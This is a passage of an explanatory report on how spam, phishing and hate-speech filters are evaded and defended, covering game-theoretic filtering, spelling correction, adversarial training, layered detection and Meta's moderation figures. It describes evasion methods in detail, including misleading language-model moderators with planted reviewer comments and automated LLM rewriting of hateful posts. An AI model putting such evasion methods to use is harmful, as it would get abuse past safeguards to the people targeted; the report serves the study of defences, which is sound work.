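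The experiment probably makes the models look somewhat weaker than they would be in use. They had to answer in one word, and Lu and colleagues found that asking for explicit reasoning reduced the effect. Some posts are also ambiguous. One post in the second collection is labelled hateful but only expresses hope that everything goes well in Berkeley that day. A model that changes its classification of such a post when given an explanation isn't obviously wrong.

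The researchers tried giving the model a second comment that defended its original verdict. With these conflicting comments, Qwen3-8B called almost every post about stereotypes hateful, so it got nearly all the hateful ones right but only 8% of the harmless ones. Telling it to set the reviewer's opinion aside and judge the post afresh raised its accuracy on harmless posts from 6% to 47%, still well below the 67% before the attack.

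Training worked much better. After Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of such exchanges, the most elaborate comments lowered its accuracy only from 88% to 85%. Two other small models improved by similar amounts. The researchers don't report testing the models on comments written in a different style, so an attacker with a new kind of argument might still succeed.

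## Defences against evasion and what they cost

Many defences, like Lu and colleagues' training on false comments, work mainly against known attacks. To address this, designers can try to predict what the attacker will do next and build the filter to counter it.

### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter operator. The spammer gains from each spam delivered and loses something with each change to a message. The operator gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and loses far more from blocking a legitimate email than from missing a spam. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 points to the spammer and each added word took away 1, so the spammer would add up to 20 words and give up on any message that needed more.

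The spammer looks for the smallest changes that will get a message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter. For "Winner! Claim today.", this might mean adding the three innocent words that lowered its odds of being spam from 200:1 to about 3:1.

The improved filter does this calculation in reverse. For each incoming email, it finds every spam message that the spammer would have turned into that email, and adds up their probabilities:

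probability that a spammer sends this email = sum of the probabilities of all the spam messages that would end up as this email

Suppose each of the three innocent words appears in 1% of spam. Under naive Bayes, all three would appear together in only one spam in a million. But if the spammer adds them deliberately, they appear in every copy of the email. Accounting for this raises the odds that the email is spam from about 3 to 1 to about 3 million to 1, so the filter blocks it.

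Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With no attack, naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. The table shows how many each filter missed under attack, when blocking a legitimate email counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam:

| What the spammer could do | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the improved filter |
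|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The improved filter also blocked fewer legitimate emails, one at most compared with two for naive Bayes. It is built on the assumption that a spammer would have disguised any message that looked like spam, so it treats an undisguised one as probably legitimate. If a spammer sent "Winner! Claim today." without any padding, the filter would therefore deliver it. The experiments didn't expose this problem because the spammer in them always made the best available changes.

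The method also assumes that the spammer knows the filter's exact word weights but doesn't know that the filter is expecting an attack. Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that in practice each side could only roughly estimate the other's costs.

When the spammer and the filter took repeated turns, the game never settled. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them in the next. The words then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. Meanwhile, the filter's performance swung between two levels.

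In some later models, the operator chooses a filter first and the spammer responds to it. This is closer to real email, where spammers can test a filter that is already running. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, add that a spammer wants to make money rather than do the filter as much damage as possible. A filter built for the worst case may therefore be too pessimistic.

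*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the operator publishes the filter and that each sender then changes a message if getting it accepted is worth more than the effort of changing it. The operator chooses the filter that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. For example, suppose lowering a message's spam score by one unit always takes the same effort, and a spammer is willing to lower it by up to six units. The operator can then set the threshold six units lower than it otherwise would. The changes the spammer is willing to make no longer get the spam through, but an honest newsletter that scores between the two thresholds has to change its wording too.

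Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function gave high values to changes that would defeat the spammer's purpose, such as removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard support vector machine even when spammers made few changes and the cost function was quite inaccurate. The method is efficient only for certain cost functions; in general, even finding a nearly optimal filter is NP-hard.

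### Cleaning the text before scoring it

An operator can also try to undo a disguise before the filter scores the message. Software can delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, correct spelling and split up words that somebody has run together. (Gmail's RETVec encoder takes a different approach and tolerates misspellings without correcting them.)

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, combined spelling correction with word splitting. In their example, the software corrects "settlment", "apayment" and "travelagency" in a fake payment notice. Their system was 94.26% accurate on about 27,000 emails dated later than its training data.

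That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 83% of those emails were legitimate, so a filter that blocked nothing would have scored 83%. The legitimate emails also all came from one company, Enron, and dated from 2002 or earlier, while the phishing emails dated from 2015 or later, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise old Enron mail.

Gröndahl and colleagues tested spelling correction on its own in their 2018 study of hate-speech classifiers. They swapped two letters inside each longer word, leaving the first and last letters in place so that people could still read it. They then tried either running a spell-checker on the altered posts or adding misspelled examples to the training data. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class:

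| Classifier and training data | No attack | Letters swapped | With spell-checker | With misspelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, same tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Same network, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
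| Word-based, hateful and offensive tweets | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The spell-checker repaired most of the damage to some classifiers but less than half of the damage to others. An attacker can also choose misspellings that a spell-checker won't fix.

Removing the spaces from posts had reduced the scores of every word-based classifier to almost nothing. The researchers were able to defend the character-based classifiers simply by deleting all spaces from both the training data and the incoming posts. This raised those classifiers' scores under the attack from about 0.55 to at least 0.72, and lowered their scores on ordinary posts by no more than 0.03.

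Cleaning can damage legitimate text, because a spell-checker may "correct" a surname, a dialect word or slang into something else. It also removes evidence, since misspellings and invisible characters can be signs of spam. It therefore makes sense to score the cleaned text and keep a record of what the cleaning changed.

### Judging what the reader sees

Hidden padding does not affect a filter that works from a picture of the message, as Microsoft's can. Such padding includes white text on a white background and the list of domains that a spammer described by Bursztein put in an invisible attachment.

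The evidence for this defence consists mostly of such examples, without detection rates before and after its use. It also takes more computation, since the operator has to render every message as an image and run software to read the text. Different mail programs may also display the same email differently. If the software passes on only the words, it loses the highlighting that makes a few words in a friendly hotel review stand out as an insult. A model that judges the image directly could avoid this last problem.

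### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the operator alters some training messages as an attacker would, keeps their correct labels and trains the filter on them along with the originals. The last column of the table above shows the effect. *Evading hate-speech detection*, a summary of the work by Gröndahl and colleagues, reports that adversarial training made evasion harder in 12 of 15 tests across five classifiers and three attacks.

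The full paper tested seven classifiers against six attacks. Adversarial training raised the F1 score by more than 0.02 in 33 of the 42 combinations. It worked best against predictable changes. When the attacker always replaced the same letters with the same numbers, one network's score fell from 0.76 to 0.09, and training brought it back to 0.77. Splitting words in two at random allows many more variations, and training against that attack restored the same network's score only to 0.66.

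The training sometimes made a classifier perform worse. The word-based classifier in the last row of the table had resisted padding, scoring 0.45 when the researchers added words from non-hateful posts. After training on padded examples, it scored 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance in its training data, where most of the non-hateful posts were offensive.

Adversarial training doubled the size of the training set in these experiments, and it protects mainly against the attacks included in that set, as Salman and colleagues found with their spam filters. If an operator adds padded hateful posts but no padded harmless ones, the classifier may also learn to treat innocent words as signs of hate.

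### Combining detectors

If three detectors each miss 10% of spam and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one spam message in a thousand. But their misses usually are related, because the same unfamiliar wording can get past several text classifiers at once. Combining detectors can also block more legitimate mail: if each wrongly blocks 0.1% of it and any one of them can block a message, together they could block up to 0.3%.

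Combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence therefore helps. Bursztein says Gmail uses a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and some undisclosed methods, so a spammer has to get the same message past all of them. Facebook engineers have described a similar aim of combining low-confidence signals into a high-confidence decision. Together, a new account, a link that many accounts posted within an hour and slightly suspicious wording are strong evidence of abuse, even though each might mean little alone.

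*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses Facebook's spam system as a case study. The system's first layers block attacks on a large scale, including attempts to probe it with many queries. Neural networks are most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker can't easily tell what caused the final decision, because it draws on several layers and comes after a delay.

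Combining layers of detection worked well against the loan emails with invisible characters, since Microsoft's other layers flagged nearly all of them. It can fail when one component controls what the others examine, as in the attack by Nasr and colleagues on Gmail's malware scanning.

### Who is sending, and how

Rewording a message doesn't change where it came from, so mail servers also check the sender's record and watch for sudden bursts of messages. Authentication lets them check whether an email with a bank's domain in the sender address came from a server the bank has authorised.

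Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured some of these effects from inside Storm, a network of hijacked computers then sending spam worldwide. Only about 24% of the emails in one campaign reached the recipients' mail servers, partly because blacklists blocked the sending computers and partly because many recipient addresses were invalid. Most email domains accepted less mail from a computer after it appeared on a major blacklist, though the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as filters learning to recognise the messages.

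They also added their own test accounts to the mailing lists. For that campaign, Gmail delivered about one message in 15,000 to the inbox, Yahoo one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. Many smaller domains seemed to have no effective protection.

Spammers have adapted to blacklists, sending limits and authentication. Kanich and colleagues say blacklists drove spammers to build networks of hijacked computers, because those machines had clean records. According to Bursztein, limits on how much one account or address can send have created a busy black market in accounts and addresses. Authentication proves only who controls a domain, so it doesn't stop a spammer who registers a new one, hijacks a business account or uses a legitimate marketing service.

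### Why small costs matter to spammers

These workarounds still cost money, and spam may not earn much per message. To find out how much it earns, Kanich and colleagues intercepted instructions on their way to Storm's hijacked computers and replaced the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, the computers tried to send almost 350 million of these emails for an online pharmacy. The emails led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total. The copied site showed an error at the checkout, so the researchers had to assume that those 28 people would have paid.

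That is one sale for every 12 million emails, or about $7.90 in revenue per million. At the time, spam services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so hiring one for this campaign would have cost more than $25,000. The advertiser would probably also have had to share the revenue with the pharmacy. The researchers calculated that hiring a service would make sense only at a twentieth of the price. Storm kept sending the emails anyway, and the researchers suspect that its operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves and so did not have to pay for a service.

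With margins this small, a defence can work without stopping every message. Suppose the operators keep half the revenue, about $3.90 per million emails, and spend $3 per million (an invented figure) on sending them. If they have to replace blacklisted computers more often and their costs rise by a dollar per million, the campaign loses money. It also loses money if a filter cuts deliveries by a quarter, because the operators' share of the revenue falls to about $2.90 while the sending costs stay the same.

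Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other campaigns, and the prices are now very old. Results varied a lot even within Storm, where one email in about 265,000 persuaded somebody to run a program disguised as software for viewing an electronic postcard, almost 50 times the rate of pharmacy sales. Fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim can also remain profitable at much higher costs than a pharmacy advertisement can.

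### Why this works less well against hate

A spammer in the pharmacy campaign needed millions of deliveries to make one sale, so a filter that stops 99% of attempts could ruin a spam business. But a hateful user who wants to frighten a particular person needs only that person to read the post, and succeeds even if it takes a hundred tries to get one past the filter.

Many hateful users aren't trying to make money, so a defence can't stop them by making their posts unprofitable. They mostly risk losing time and an account, and some may enjoy finding wording that gets past the filter. They also lose less by rewording a post than an advertiser does. Game-theoretic models are hard to apply to these users because the operator has to estimate how much an author values getting a post through.

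Sender signals help less for a similar reason. A hateful post may come from a person's only account, with years of ordinary activity, real friends and no burst of messages, so its sending pattern doesn't distinguish it from the person's harmless posts. A poor reputation score could also do harm if it led the platform to block those harmless posts.

These signals are still useful against organised abuse, such as a campaign in which hundreds of new accounts attack one person or repost the same video. The platform depends much more on understanding the text and its context when it judges a single post from an ordinary account.

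### Do real attackers use these methods?

Many of the attacks that researchers study use gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the model's score. An attacker can use them to find the most effective changes, but calculating them normally requires access to the model's internal weights. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers use much simpler methods, and that this is why security teams haven't prioritised defences against gradient-based attacks.

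Researchers found no incidents involving gradient-based or similar attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then asked a security company for data from its neural network for detecting phishing websites. In July 2022, the network could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

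In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers tend to measure an attacker's effort in queries, but a review of 88 papers on such attacks found only three that gave any cost in money and none that counted the attackers' working time.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malicious intent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders normally can't see a model's gradients or query it.

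This is good evidence that simple methods still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector classified with low confidence, so they exclude any page that it confidently accepted. Incident databases likewise include only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides on whether real attackers compute gradients.

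Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could also search systematically by random trial and error instead of using gradients. This takes more attempts, but software can make them, and language models can now suggest changes that keep the text readable.

Part of Apruzzese and colleagues' argument is that attackers will choose the cheapest method that works. By that reasoning, attackers will use automated rewriting if language models make it cheap enough. Kulal and colleagues cite an experiment in which phishing emails written by ChatGPT, Claude and Bard evaded detection more than 70% of the time, and another in which spam written by ChatGPT cut a filter's accuracy from 96% to 78%. The clearest evidence that automated rewriting can work is Jian and colleagues' 12-round test against language-model moderators. But this was also an experiment by researchers, so it doesn't show how many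 attackers do the same.

Cheaper writing will probably help spammers less than these figures suggest, because they still need accounts, internet addresses that aren't blocklisted, and a website that stays up long enough to take orders. But someone posting hate needs only an ordinary account, and a language model could do most of the rewording for them.

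## What happens when hateful content gets through

A platform can count the hateful posts it removes, but it can only estimate how many it misses. The two kinds of figure often seem to conflict. In 2021, Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it found more than 97% before any user complained. The same year, Facebook employees estimated that automatic removal dealt with only 3% to 5% of the hate speech people saw. Both figures can be right because the first leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed.

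### What a proactive rate leaves out

The 97% is Facebook's proactive rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this as the share of the content Facebook acted on that it found before users reported it. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages. The software removes 48, and Facebook removes two more after users report them. The proactive rate is 48 out of 50, or 96%, although 950 hateful messages are still up. The rate would also be 96% if 9,950 were still up, and it would rise if users reported fewer messages.

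The rate does show whether software or users did most of the finding. According to AdExchanger (2020), it rose from 24% when Facebook began publishing it to 95% by the second quarter of 2020, so software had taken over most of the work from users.

The much lower estimate comes from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Seetharaman, Horwitz and Scheck described them in *Facebook Says AI Will Clean Up the Platform. Its Own Engineers Have Doubts* (The Wall Street Journal, October 2021). In March 2021, a team of employees estimated that automated systems were removing posts that accounted for 3% to 5% of hate speech views. A 2019 estimate was 2%.

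Facebook replied that removal was only part of its work. Guy Rosen, a vice-president, wrote that the company also demotes posts that are probably hateful when it isn't certain enough to remove them. Rosen argued that people should look at prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that go to violating content.

| Measure | What it divides | Facebook's figure in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Hateful posts found before a user report ÷ all hateful posts acted on | Over 97% |
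| Internal estimate | Views of hate speech that automatic removal prevented ÷ all views of hate speech | 3% to 5% |
| Prevalence | Views of hate speech ÷ all views of content | About 0.05% |

The last two rows together suggest that automatic removal made little difference to what people saw. If it prevented 5% of hateful views and 5 in every 10,000 views were still hateful, about 5.3 would have been hateful without it. Prevalence had nearly halved in the previous three quarters, so most of the fall must have come from other causes, such as demotion, human review or changes in what people posted and viewed.

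An outside auditor examined Facebook's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had stated them fairly under its own criteria, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). This is good evidence that Meta calculated the figures correctly, but even a correct proactive rate leaves out everything Meta missed.

TikTok's proactive rate has the same limitation. The company told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in July 2026 that it had removed 98% of violating content in Australia before a user reported it, the technology magazine Information Age reported. That figure covers violations of all TikTok's rules, not just those on hateful content, and excludes violating content that TikTok didn't remove. When the Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, reported more than 400 antisemitic and extremist videos to TikTok, the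 company removed 64% of them, according to the charity's *OHPI Royal Commission evidence shows infrastructural failure to manage online hate*.

### How much hate people see

Facebook first reported the prevalence of hate speech for the third quarter of 2020, when it accounted for 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views (iTnews, *Facebook says hate speech seen in one out of 1000 views*). By May 2021, the figure had fallen to 6 (Glenday, 2021, *Hate speech comprises 6 of every 10,000 Facebook views despite improvement*). In July 2026, Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told the royal commission that hateful conduct made up roughly 0.02% of content, or 2 in 10,000 (Michael West Media, 2026, *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*). Another witness at the hearings quoted Meta's figure as 0.01% of views, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

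Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, gives no sign that hateful content has become more prevalent. It describes prevalence as consistent across most types of violation and lists only nudity and violent content as exceptions.

Prevalence is a better measure of what users experience than the proactive rate, but it is still a rough guide to how well a filter works. It falls if people watch more harmless videos, even if they see just as much hate as before. It also counts only content that Meta's rules forbid and its labellers recognise. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, so the newest figures may not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

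A percentage this small can also mean a large number of views. Andre Oboler, who runs the Online Hate Prevention Institute, calculated that Australian users each see nearly six pieces of hateful material a year on Facebook (577,430 per 100,000 users) and about eight on Instagram (791,758 per 100,000). The Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* puts the worldwide total for Facebook at roughly 5.8 billion views a year, but that must be a slip, since nearly six views each for three billion users would be about 17 billion.

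These averages don't show who sees the hate. Someone whose feed is mostly football may see none in a year, while a politician or a member of a targeted group may see it every day. Meta could not give the commission a breakdown by targeted group because it does not track hateful conduct that way, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*.

### The Christchurch video

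One post can do serious harm while barely affecting prevalence. The Christchurch gunman, who killed 51 people at two mosques in March 2019, broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said, in two posts by Chris Sonderby and Guy Rosen later that month, that fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live and none reported it. The first report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, a tiny number for a service with billions of users.

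Facebook's classifier did not flag the original broadcast, even though nobody had disguised it. Rosen explained that such systems learn from thousands of examples, and that videos of this kind were too rare to supply them. A more sensitive classifier could have flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, which can look very similar, and reviewers might have missed the real attack among the false alarms.

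Facebook now had fingerprints to match the copies against. Matching stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook caught in the first 24 hours, but the other 300,000 appeared on the site before Facebook took them down. These figures exclude any copies it never found.

Some of the 300,000 were edited deliberately to evade detection. Rosen described a group that worked together to keep uploading such versions. Many other people changed the video without trying to evade detection, by filming it on a television or computer screen or cutting it to fit a news report. Either kind of change could require a new fingerprint. Facebook therefore started matching the soundtrack as well, since a screen recording may look quite different from the original but sound much the same.

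Facebook could also have handled user reports of the video faster. It had a quick route for reviewing live videos reported as possible suicides, but users reported this one for other reasons, so it went through a different procedure.

### Myanmar, where there was little to evade

The main failure in Myanmar was that Facebook had hardly any working moderation in Burmese. From August 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh to escape killings and rapes by Myanmar's army. The UN's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

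The mission itself used Facebook's reporting system four times to report a post that called a human rights defender a traitor and had attracted comments calling for the person's death. Each time, Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. It removed the post several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company.

A Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018) found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing content for Facebook could speak Burmese. Facebook's translation tool was no substitute for Burmese-speaking reviewers, as it turned a call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow.

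In 2018, BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, published *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar*, which Facebook had commissioned. BSR identified the use of Zawgyi, an older way of storing Burmese letters, as a technical obstacle. Most phones in Myanmar used it instead of Unicode, so the same word can reach the software as two different strings of numbers. For a classifier, this is much like a word disguised with look-alike letters, although the difference came from people's phones and not from an attempt to evade detection.

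There was also deliberate deception, mostly about who was speaking. In August 2018, Facebook removed pages that posed as independent sources of news and opinion while covertly pushing the military's messages. Even a classifier that understood Burmese perfectly might have missed some of these pages because they hid who ran them, though it would have had a much better chance of catching the open calls for killing.

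Facebook then hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers and improved its software. Its proactive rate for hate speech in Myanmar rose from 13% at the end of 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. The rate doesn't measure how much hate speech Facebook missed. By then, most of the Rohingya who fled Myanmar had left.

Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. Nobody has established how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. The army carried out most of it and did not need Facebook to issue orders. The UN mission said the effect of Facebook posts needed an independent and thorough examination, and regretted that the company had not provided data on hate speech in the country.

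### Does online hate cause attacks?

Hateful posts and violent attacks often increase together, but both may be responses to the same event, such as a terrorist attack or a surge in immigration. To test whether the posts cause the violence, researchers need something that changes people's exposure to online hate without otherwise affecting violence.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) examined more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany, along with posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. In weeks when the page carried more posts about refugees, attacks rose more in towns with many users of the page than in otherwise similar towns with few. This pattern largely disappeared when Facebook or the local internet went down, but it should have continued if those towns were simply more hostile to refugees.

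In a 2018 interview with The New York Times, the researchers estimated that the effect accounted for about a tenth of anti-refugee violence.

An outage blocks hateful posts, but it also blocks news, arguments against those posts, and private messages in which people might plan an attack. The study is good evidence that social media can spread violence, but it can't show how much violence a classifier would prevent by removing only the worst posts.

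A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022), came closer to testing moderation itself. It examined Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018. The law required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. The study compared towns with different numbers of far-right Facebook users before and after the law. If the law worked by cleaning up social media, it should have made the most difference where far-right use was highest.

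Researchers found that posts became less hateful, and that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about one percentage point more in towns where far-right social media use was one standard deviation higher. This effect is small, and because it is a difference between towns, it doesn't show how much hate crime fell nationally.

The law worked through complaints and fines, and platforms could comply using people, software or both. Some users may also have toned down their posts because they expected removal. So the study supports the idea that moderation can reduce violence a little, but neither study varied a filter's accuracy, so neither can show how many attacks would follow if a filter's recall fell from, for example, 90% to 80%.

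### Meta turns its filters down

In January 2025, Meta decided to let more hateful content through. It now searches mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and relies more on users to report less severe violations, which include most hateful conduct. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the change meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

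According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, added signals to some classifiers, and raised the thresholds for removal. In some cases it also required several layers of review. Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook acted on 5.8 million pieces of hateful content in the last quarter of 2024 and 3.4 million in the next, its lowest figure since 2018. By the third quarter of 2025, the number was 1.2 million, 79% lower than in the last quarter of 2024. Instagram's number fell 73% over the same period, from 7.4 million to 2 million.

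Good was asked at the royal commission for a plausible explanation of the 79% fall and replied, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. The fall has several possible causes. Meta also rewrote its rules at the same time to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned, so some of the missing removals are posts that it no longer considers violations. The rule change affects the prevalence figure too, because posts that are now allowed don't count towards it, however many people see them.

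The Online Hate Prevention Institute argues that removals can't fall by 79% without prevalence rising. It says that either Meta used to remove huge amounts of hate that nobody would have seen, or the prevalence metric is missing something.

The first explanation is more plausible than it sounds. If Meta's prevalence figure is 0.01%, Oboler's estimate of nearly six hateful views a year implies that a typical user views about 158 items a day. Three billion users would then view about 43 trillion items in a quarter, and raising prevalence by 0.01 percentage points would take another 4.3 billion hateful views. Facebook removed 4.6 million fewer items in the third quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2024, so those items would need to average over 900 views each to raise prevalence that much. If prevalence is 0.02%, they would need about half as many. Most comments probably get far fewer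 views. Prevalence could therefore stay flat while millions more hateful comments stay up, including some that the people they insult will read.

Meta's figures for other kinds of content have been less steady. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook about tripled, from 0.06% to 0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed one increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it attributed another largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. It attributed the latest increase to world events. Labelling changes may explain much of the rise, but Meta has acknowledged that weaker enforcement caused some of it.

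### What outsiders have measured since

The largest outside study is by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long criticised the platforms. It used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports the results, including the fourfold rise in its headline. But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending more political content. The last two columns of the table take this into account:

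| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

After the change, a comment was about 1.7 times as likely to be hateful or threatening, but no more likely to be bullying. The politicians received over four times as many threats, which matters to them even though much of the increase came from the larger volume of comments.

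The study has no comparison group, such as similar politicians on a platform that did not change its rules. The second period also included the start of Donald Trump's second term, which could have made political comments angrier regardless of Meta's filters. The researchers report that the classification was about 79% accurate. The rise in the rate of hate is consistent with weaker filtering, but the study can't show how much of the rise weaker filtering caused.

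User reports made up for little of the drop in Meta's automatic removals. Between the same two periods, the number of items Meta removed automatically fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights group, had reported an earlier rise. Its researchers collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between January and early April 2025 and used a classifier to find the antisemitic ones. The average number of antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to 29.9 a day after 4 February, according to the news agency JNS. That date was four weeks after Meta's announcement, but it was also the day Trump proposed that the United States take over Gaza, which may well have provoked some of the comments.

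Other groups have reported content to see whether Meta removes it. In early 2026, the ADL reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram that it considered hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. The Online Hate Prevention Institute reported 950 posts on Facebook, and Meta removed 54% of them. The two groups chose different material and may have applied stricter definitions than Meta's rules do. Neither figure comes with a matching test from before 2025, so they can't show that Meta has got worse at handling reports. Some failures are older than the change. One post denying the Holocaust stayed on Instagram for about three and a half years despite six reports, until Meta's Oversight Board took up the case.

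These tests show a weakness in relying on reports, because a report helps only if the platform makes the right decision. Meta initially found that at least four antisemitic posts reported during the royal commission's hearings did not break its rules, and removed them only after a further review. TikTok's software correctly blocked an antisemitic comment, but a human moderator restored it when its author appealed, and it stayed up for weeks.

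Good told the commission that Meta carefully monitors how much hateful content stays up because nobody reports it, and accepted that the company already has AI tools that could detect antisemitic posts at scale. In the first half of 2026, Meta used such tools, in this case language models, to find nudity that its older systems had missed, and the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell by about a quarter.

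## What happens when lawful speech is removed

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was making its filters less sensitive because they removed too many innocent people's posts. A filter can do this even if it correctly leaves up 99% of harmless posts, because harmless posts far outnumber hateful ones.

Platforms also remove a lot of lawful speech on purpose, because their rules forbid insults that no law prohibits. These removals are not false positives, and people who object to them disagree with the rule.

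### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users write a million posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. A classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 hateful posts and 9,990 acceptable ones, so about 8% of its flags are right. If the platform deleted everything flagged, it would delete about 11 acceptable posts for every hateful one.

For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one acceptable post in 1,110. This problem is hard to see in a typical test collection, which contains a far higher proportion of hateful posts than a real feed. On a test set of 1,000 hateful and 1,000 acceptable posts, the same classifier would flag 900 of the hateful posts and 10 of the acceptable ones, a precision of 99%.

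Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates:

| Threshold | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |

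The high threshold suits automatic deletion better, though it misses four times as many hateful posts as the middle one. The low threshold might suit a system that only demotes posts, or one with enough reviewers to read 50,000 of them.

Defences against disguised hate speech can worsen the trade-off between catching hateful posts and flagging acceptable ones. Suppose the operator starts treating odd spellings as suspicious. The classifier now catches 50 of the 100 hateful posts that the middle threshold missed, but its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. It therefore flags another 1,998 acceptable posts, or about 40 for each extra hateful one. Many of these would probably contain slang, dialect or algospeak. Goldzycher and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they retrained a classifier on mostly hateful posts and it began flagging nearly every neutral mention of a protected group.

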